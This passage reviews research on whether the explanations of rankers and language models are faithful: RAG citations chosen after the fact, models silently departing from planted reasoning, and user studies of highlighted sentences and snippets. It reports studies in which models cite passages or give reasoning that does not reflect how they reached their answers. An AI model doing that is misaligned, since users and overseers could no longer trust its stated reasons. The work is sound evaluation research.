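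To look for it, they had Command R+, a language model built to cite its sources, answer questions using five documents. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a document that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

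Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and also checked what it cited when they planted nothing. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still there.

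With retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited, this happened for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. The check mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited 79 to 90% of these somewhere in its new answer, but the planted words don't explain that high rate, because it cited 100% without them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11 to 20%.

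Even these lower figures are hard to interpret, because the changed cartoon summary contains words from the claim, and a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not whether the original answer came from the model's memory.

A reranker that scores a page and then quotes a sentence in support could fail in the same way. To test this, one could copy a few words from the quoted sentence into the bean page's recipe. If the reranker then quoted the recipe instead but gave the page the same score, it would probably be choosing its quotes by their wording.

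The other analogy concerns reasoning that comes before the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, gave 12 open models 7,186 problems, and started each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. They counted only cases where this argument contradicted the model's normal reasoning. To pass as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions:

- The inserted argument changes the position that the model takes in its reasoning or in its answer.
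- The reasoning and the answer agree, both with and without the inserted argument, or the model explains why it changed its mind.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures came from the second condition, so this figure doesn't measure how often their reasoning had no effect. Typically, a model accepted the flawed argument and then gave a different answer without saying what was wrong with the argument, which Han and colleagues call a "silent correction". This was especially common in mathematics and programming, where models passed only 28% and 24% of the time, compared with 70% for legal questions.

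A silent correction can improve accuracy, since the model avoids a planted mistake, but the text then no longer explains the answer. The equivalent for Verbal-R3 would be a comment that the bean page gives no storage time, followed by a score of 5.

Training may contribute to the problem. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful cases from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that this training rewards correct answers and the right format, but not agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Khan and Bhuyan likewise found that citations did not improve in three search models trained with rewards for correct answers. A reranker rewarded only for the quality of its ranking would have the same gap, since its reward would not depend on whether its comments matched its scores.

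## What people do better, and worse, when shown selected sentences

The usefulness of selected sentences depends on the task. A searcher deciding whether to open a page needs different information from them than an engineer trying to learn why the page ranks third.

### Judging web pages from 5, 10 or 15 sentences

Leonhardt and colleagues ran a user study with Select-And-Rank, whose selector and ranker are trained together. They drew 30 queries at random from the TREC-DL test set. For each query, they took one page that the official assessors had judged relevant and one judged irrelevant. Each of the 60 pages came in four versions: the full text, and the 5, 10 and 15 sentences that the linear selector rated highest.

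The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged 12 texts, which gave 960 judgements, or about four for each version of each page. Nobody saw two versions of the same page.

The paper's appendix shows what participants saw. They first read instructions with an example query about what "love" means in tennis. They then saw one query at a time, with the text below it, one sentence per line, and answered whether the document contained information that helps to answer the query. They also reported whether they had used their browser's search function. Between tasks, they could rest on a separate page so that breaks would not inflate the recorded times. An answer was correct if it matched the assessors' grade, where 0 meant irrelevant and anything higher meant relevant.

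The more sentences people saw, the longer they took and the more often they used the search function. Their accuracy stayed roughly stable and was highest with 15 sentences. Leonhardt and colleagues suspect that accuracy dropped for full pages because participants searched for the query words instead of reading. The paper doesn't report a comparison of participants who searched with those who didn't, which would be a simple check.

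The peak at 15 sentences may also be due to chance. Each version received about 240 judgements. Even if the true accuracy were 80% for every version, two versions could differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. The researchers mention no significance test for this study.

Accuracy held up when participants saw only five sentences, less than a tenth of an average TREC-DL page. A searcher could save time this way without making many more mistakes. But the study doesn't show that Select-And-Rank chooses better sentences than a simpler method would, because participants saw no other kind of extract. Any short extract is quicker to read than a full page, and since web pages often give their main information early, the first 15 sentences might have worked just as well.

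Overall accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. The selector picks the sentences that best match the query even on an irrelevant page, which could make the page look more relevant than it is. A heading such as "How long do I hold yoga poses?" suggests that the answer follows, whether or not it does. Shorter texts could have led people to accept more irrelevant pages and miss fewer relevant ones, with no change in overall accuracy.

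### Why the study doesn't test faithfulness

Leonhardt and colleagues conclude from participants' accuracy that the sentences are "faithful" explanations to users. However, the study used only the selector. Participants never saw a score or a rank, and nobody compared their answers with the ranker's. Replacing the ranker with a random number generator would have left all 960 judgements unchanged, so the results can't show how the ranker reached its scores.

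Participants also saw less text than the ranker, at most 15 sentences from each page compared with the ranker's 20 in the main experiments. The instructions call the text a document and don't present it as an explanation of anything, so participants had no reason to think about a ranker.

Judging a page well can even lead someone to misjudge the ranker. Suppose the ranker wrongly puts a page about cooking beans first because the page is full of the words "beans" and "fridge", though it never says how long beans keep. A participant who reads the selected sentences and answers that the page doesn't help is correct, and raises the study's accuracy. Asked where the ranker had put the page, the same participant would probably guess a low rank and be wrong.

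The two tasks can also call for different sentences. When a page ranks high because of its introduction but answers the query much later, the searcher needs the answer and the engineer needs the introduction.

Leonhardt and colleagues also suggest showing the selected sentences on the results page, so that users can avoid clickbait. Their study supports this use better than the claim of faithfulness, but the shortest text in the study had five sentences, and search engines usually show only one or two for each result.

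### Snippets and short labels

Search engines already show short extracts, or snippets, that match the query. Tombros and Sanderson called this "query-biased summarization", as Rahimi, Kim and colleagues note in *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries*. A snippet can help people choose a page even if it doesn't explain how the search engine scored that page.

Rahimi and colleagues tested whether adding a label of a few words to a snippet would help people. For the query "Obamacare", a snippet might quote a sentence about a tax to offset the costs, while the label would be "impacts on medicare tax". They built 240 search tasks from 36 Wikipedia articles. In each task, Mechanical Turk workers read a description of what a user wanted and chose among five sections of the same article, only one of which was right. Three workers did each task with snippets alone, and three with both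 snippets and labels.

Workers chose correctly 66% of the time when they saw only snippets and 91% of the time when they also saw labels. With labels, their average time for correct answers fell by 22% or 35%, depending on how the researchers averaged it.

These effects are large, but no model wrote the labels, and a real system would sometimes give a wrong or vague one. Each label named its section's topic, and the right answer was defined as the section on the topic the user wanted. The researchers also generally rejected a worker's set of four tasks if more than two answers were wrong, which probably made the snippets look better than they were.

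The snippets may have done poorly because all five sections came from the article named in the query, so a sentence that matched the query did little to distinguish the sections. Selected sentences would have the same weakness if the sentence from each page in the top ten showed only that the page was about cooked beans.

### Catching a classifier's mistakes

Highlighted sentences might also help people notice when a system is wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang tested this in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (2021), using a system that filters films by genre. They showed 200 Mechanical Turk workers plot summaries, each with two or three genres that a classifier had predicted, and asked whether all the genres were right. Half of the films had at least one wrong genre, but the workers didn't know the proportion.

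Each worker judged ten films with each of four interfaces. One was plain, one showed the classifier's confidence in each genre, one highlighted sentences, and one did both. To choose the highlights, the researchers ran the classifier on each sentence alone and converted the probability P of the genre into a colour strength:

strength = max(0, P − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with a probability of 0.8 gets a strength of 0.6, and one with 0.5 or less gets no colour. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which add up a weight for each word, so these highlights probably reflect how the model works more closely than most highlights for neural rankers do. However, they leave out every sentence that counted against the genre.

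The table gives the results. The last column follows from the other two, because half of the films had correct predictions.

| Interface | Judgements correct | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.7% | 81% | 34% |
| Confidence values | 57.7% | 82% | 33% |
| Highlighted sentences | 60.4% | 80% | 41% |
| Both | 62.2% | 83% | 41% |

People were significantly more accurate than with the plain interface only when they had both features. Highlighting seems to have helped mainly by making them more critical of the classifier. With highlighting alone, they agreed with it 69.7% of the time, significantly less than the 73.3% with the plain interface, but they still accepted most of its mistakes.

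Highlighting can expose a classifier's mistake. In one example, the classifier wrongly labelled a film as crime, and the most strongly highlighted sentence introduced "an L.A. insurance agent with a problem on his hands". Qu and colleagues think the word "agent" misled the classifier. A reader could see that the sentence was poor evidence for that label.

The researchers also report that people with these aids did better than the system, but only because they had chosen the films so that the system was right on half of them. If it had been right on 90% of films and people had behaved the same way, they would have been correct 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 41%, or about 79% of the time, with both aids. That is better than the 76% for the plain interface but worse than the 90% they would get by always agreeing with the system. This is only a rough estimate, because people might trust a more accurate system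 more. It suggests that highlights are more useful for checking doubtful results than for reviewing everything.

Highlighting seemed to help most with difficult genres. For films labelled as period pieces, accuracy rose from 38.1% with the plain interface to 51.1% with highlighting, and Qu and colleagues suggest the highlights helped people understand what the genre means. But this was the only one of 16 genres where the interface made a statistically significant difference, and we would expect about one such result by chance in 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold.

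### More confidence without clearly better judgement

Two years later, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) ran a laboratory study with a similar design, *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features on How Users Scrutinize Machine-Predicted Categories*, and also interviewed the participants. They asked 30 people, mostly graduate students, whether medical articles belonged to a topic a classifier had predicted, such as mortality in research on Covid-19. Each participant judged 12 articles from the title and abstract alone, and 12 with confidence values and highlighted sentences. Again, half of the predictions were wrong.

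| Measure | Plain | With both aids |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements correct | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Average time per article | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |

The differences in time and confidence were significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. With only 360 judgements per interface, the study could easily have missed a 4.5-point improvement like the one in the film study, so the two results don't conflict. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because any improvement in accuracy was much smaller, and confident people may be less likely to check for mistakes.

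The interviews suggest several reasons why the aids didn't help more. Some participants read only the highlighted sentences, so they couldn't notice evidence elsewhere. Twelve of the 30 believed that a stronger colour meant more topic words, although one word with a large weight could be enough to produce it. Ten lost trust after seeing highlights that made no sense. Two rejected correct topics because the confidence value was close to 60%.

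Highlighting could also pass the classifier's mistakes on to the reader. Some participants accepted a wrong topic because they saw its keywords in the highlighted sentences and the confidence value was high. They didn't check whether those keywords described the article's main subject, and in some articles the keywords only described future research. The classifier had made the same mistake because it counted words without regard to context. A highlight that faithfully shows what misled a model can expose the error, as with the insurance agent, or mislead the reader in the same way.

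A ranker's highlights could have the same effect. If a page says "Next week I'll cover how long cooked beans keep in the fridge", a ranker that matches words may score the page highly because of that sentence. The sentence would be a faithful explanation of the score, but a hurried searcher might think the page has the answer.

Results from other studies are mixed too. Qu and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that when a classifier was less accurate than people working alone, explanations helped in some tasks but not others. When the classifier was more accurate, explanations could make people more accurate than they were alone, but not as accurate as the classifier.

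### When explaining the score makes people less accurate

*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to document ranking. It was motivated by tasks such as finding reviewers for a scientific paper, where a model scores many candidates and a person makes the final choice. In the experiment, 271 online participants read a short summary and chose which of three news articles it came from, under a time limit. Each article had an affinity score, which measures the similarity between a language model's representations of the article and the summary.

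For easy questions, the three articles were about different subjects, and the highest-scoring article was always the correct one. For hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in details, and the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, no better than a random guess.

A control group saw only the scores. The other participants also saw highlights in the articles from one of four methods:

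- SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, highlighted the words that raised or lowered the affinity score.
- BERTSum, a summarization model, highlighted each article's key sentences without regard to the question.
- Two methods that the researchers designed for the task highlighted sentences or phrases similar to details in the summary.

Compared with the control group, participants shown SHAP highlights were less accurate, and those shown BERTSum highlights were slower and less accurate. Participants shown the task-specific highlights were faster and more accurate. Yet an overwhelming majority of every group shown highlights thought the highlights had helped.

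On hard questions, even a faithful explanation of the score could do harm by drawing attention to words that all the articles share. For example, one summary in the study is about a Chilean volcano that erupted twice in a week and mentions a 12-mile exclusion zone. If all three articles covered the eruption, words such as "volcano" might explain their high scores, but only details such as the size of the exclusion zone would tell them apart. The researchers didn't design the study to test this, and SHAP's highlights may also have been unfaithful or hard to read.

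The task-specific highlights point to text in the article that a person can compare with the summary, but they don't explain the affinity score. The study is therefore the clearest evidence here that people can do better with highlights that don't explain the model than with highlights meant to explain it.

Researchers shouldn't rely on asking people whether an explanation helped, because all four methods would have scored well on a questionnaire, including the two that made people less accurate. Similarly, in the film study, confidence values alone made the task seem easier but left accuracy at 57.7%.

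### Letting readers decide when to stop

These studies fixed in advance how much text people saw or which parts were highlighted. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) instead put the sentences in order and let readers stop when they had seen enough to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted a claim. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, chose the most informative sentence first, then repeatedly chose the one that added most to those already selected.

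The researchers measured the quality of an order by how soon a reader would have enough evidence:

score = 1 / (r − r* + 1)

Here r is the number of sentences a reader has to read in the given order, and r* is the smallest number needed in the best order. For example, either sentence 2 or sentence 4 of the bean page is enough to confirm the claim that cooked beans keep in the fridge for three to four days, so r* is 1. If the sentence about containers comes first and sentence 2 comes next, r is 2 and the score is 0.5.

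GPT-4o's average score was 0.75 when it chose one sentence at a time and 0.69 when it ordered all the sentences at once. When it chose one at a time, it scored 0.94 for claims that needed only one sentence but 0.51 for those that needed three or more. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 0.88 on half of the claims, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o, so better models can improve the order.

Five computer science students then checked 100 claims under two conditions. In one, they revealed GPT-4o's sentences one at a time. In the other, they saw a fixed set of sentences that a language model had selected, and they couldn't ask for more. Each student judged 20 claims in each condition.

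| Measure | One sentence at a time | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| "Can't decide" | 5% | 23% |
| Average number of sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the difference comes from claims that students couldn't decide, which suggests that the fixed selections often left out evidence they needed. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a better order and how much from being able to ask for more sentences. Letting readers reveal more sentences after the fixed selection could separate the two.

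The study is also small, and every claim had enough evidence somewhere among the candidate sentences, so readers who kept going would always find it. In a web search, many pages don't contain the answer, and a reader might go through many sentences before giving up. Alt and colleagues counted sentences rather than measuring time, so we don't know whether the extra clicks cancelled out some of the savings.

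Still, the result suggests that systems like Select-And-Rank could serve readers better by showing one or two sentences and letting them ask for more, instead of showing a fixed number. An engineer who wants to understand the page's score might need a different order. After showing sentence 2 of the bean page, a system designed for readers would put sentence 4 near the end because it repeats the answer. But if the ranker had relied on both sentences, an explanation of the score should include both.

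### Speed, accuracy and perceived help

The studies used different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The directions of the effects are easier to compare:

| Task and aid | Accuracy | Time or reading | Did people think it helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging web pages from 5 to 15 sentences | Roughly stable | Faster | Not measured |
| Choosing a Wikipedia section with labels | Higher | Faster | Not measured |
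| Checking film genres with highlighting alone | No significant change | No significant change | Yes |
| Checking film genres with highlighting and confidence values | Higher | No significant change | Yes |
| Checking medical topics with highlighting and confidence values | No significant change | Slower | Yes |
| Matching articles with SHAP highlights | Lower | – | Yes |
| Matching articles with task-specific highlights | Higher | Faster | Yes |
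| Checking claims one sentence at a time | Higher | Fewer sentences | Not measured |

People saved time when they had less text to read. When researchers added highlights to a complete text, people usually took as long as they did without them, or longer, perhaps because they had to read the text and interpret the highlights. The task-specific highlights of Kim and colleagues were an exception. They marked the details that people had to compare, and the time limit may have encouraged people to use them.

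Only the studies of films and medical topics directly measured whether people could catch a model's mistakes. The improvement was modest in the film study and uncertain in the medical study. Participants in Select-And-Rank's user study had no model decision to check.

All of these tasks have a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the model works, such as whether a page is relevant or whether a film is a crime film. Someone can therefore do well at them without learning anything about the model.

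### An experiment on understanding the ranker

To test whether selected sentences help people understand a ranker, researchers would have to ask people to predict what it does, but they did not do this in any of the user studies described here. Qu and colleagues point out that explanations of classifiers might help people guess a system's output without helping them judge whether it is right. They cite several evaluations in which people guessed a classifier's prediction.

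A simple version would show participants a query and a few sentences from each of two pages, and ask which page the ranker put higher. Random guesses would be right half the time. The ranker should select only about five sentences from each page, so that participants can see everything it received.

The choice of page pairs matters because people could often predict the ranker's choice just by judging relevance. If the ranker agrees with the assessors on 80% of pairs and a participant agrees with them on 90%, the participant would predict the ranker's choice on 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) without knowing anything about the ranker. On the pairs that the ranker got wrong, the same participant would predict its choice only 10% of the time. The experiment should therefore include many such pairs and report them separately.

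Different groups would see different sentences from the same pages:

- the sentences that the ranker received
- random sentences of similar length that it didn't receive
- the first sentences on the page
- sentences that another person chose as the most relevant

If people made equally good predictions from random sentences, the selected ones would have given them no special information about the ranker. Sentences chosen by a person are a harder comparison, because they should be at least as useful as the ranker's for judging relevance. If people made better predictions from the ranker's sentences than from these on the pairs it got wrong, they would probably have learned something about the ranker itself.

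To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in correct predictions, the experiment would need about 400 judgements for each kind of text, compared with about 240 in Select-And-Rank's user study. Researchers could also check that the method works by including the ranker that learned to rely on the planted sentence "THIS IS A BUG". People who saw its selected sentences should soon learn to predict its rankings, while people who saw other sentences from the same pages should not.

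Participants could also predict the effect of a change. Researchers might show them the bean page's selected sentences, ask whether the page would fall below its neighbour if the owner deleted sentence 2, and then run the ranker to check their answers. This question is harder because the current selection doesn't show which sentence would replace sentence 2.

Good predictions would not prove that the score depended on the content of the sentences. If a selector encoded its relevance assessment in its choice of sentences, participants could learn the code, as the ranker had. To guard against this, researchers could show the selected sentences and the ranker's actual order only during a practice phase, then test people on the full text of new pages. People who had practised with the ranker's own sentences should predict its order better than people who had practised with other sentences.
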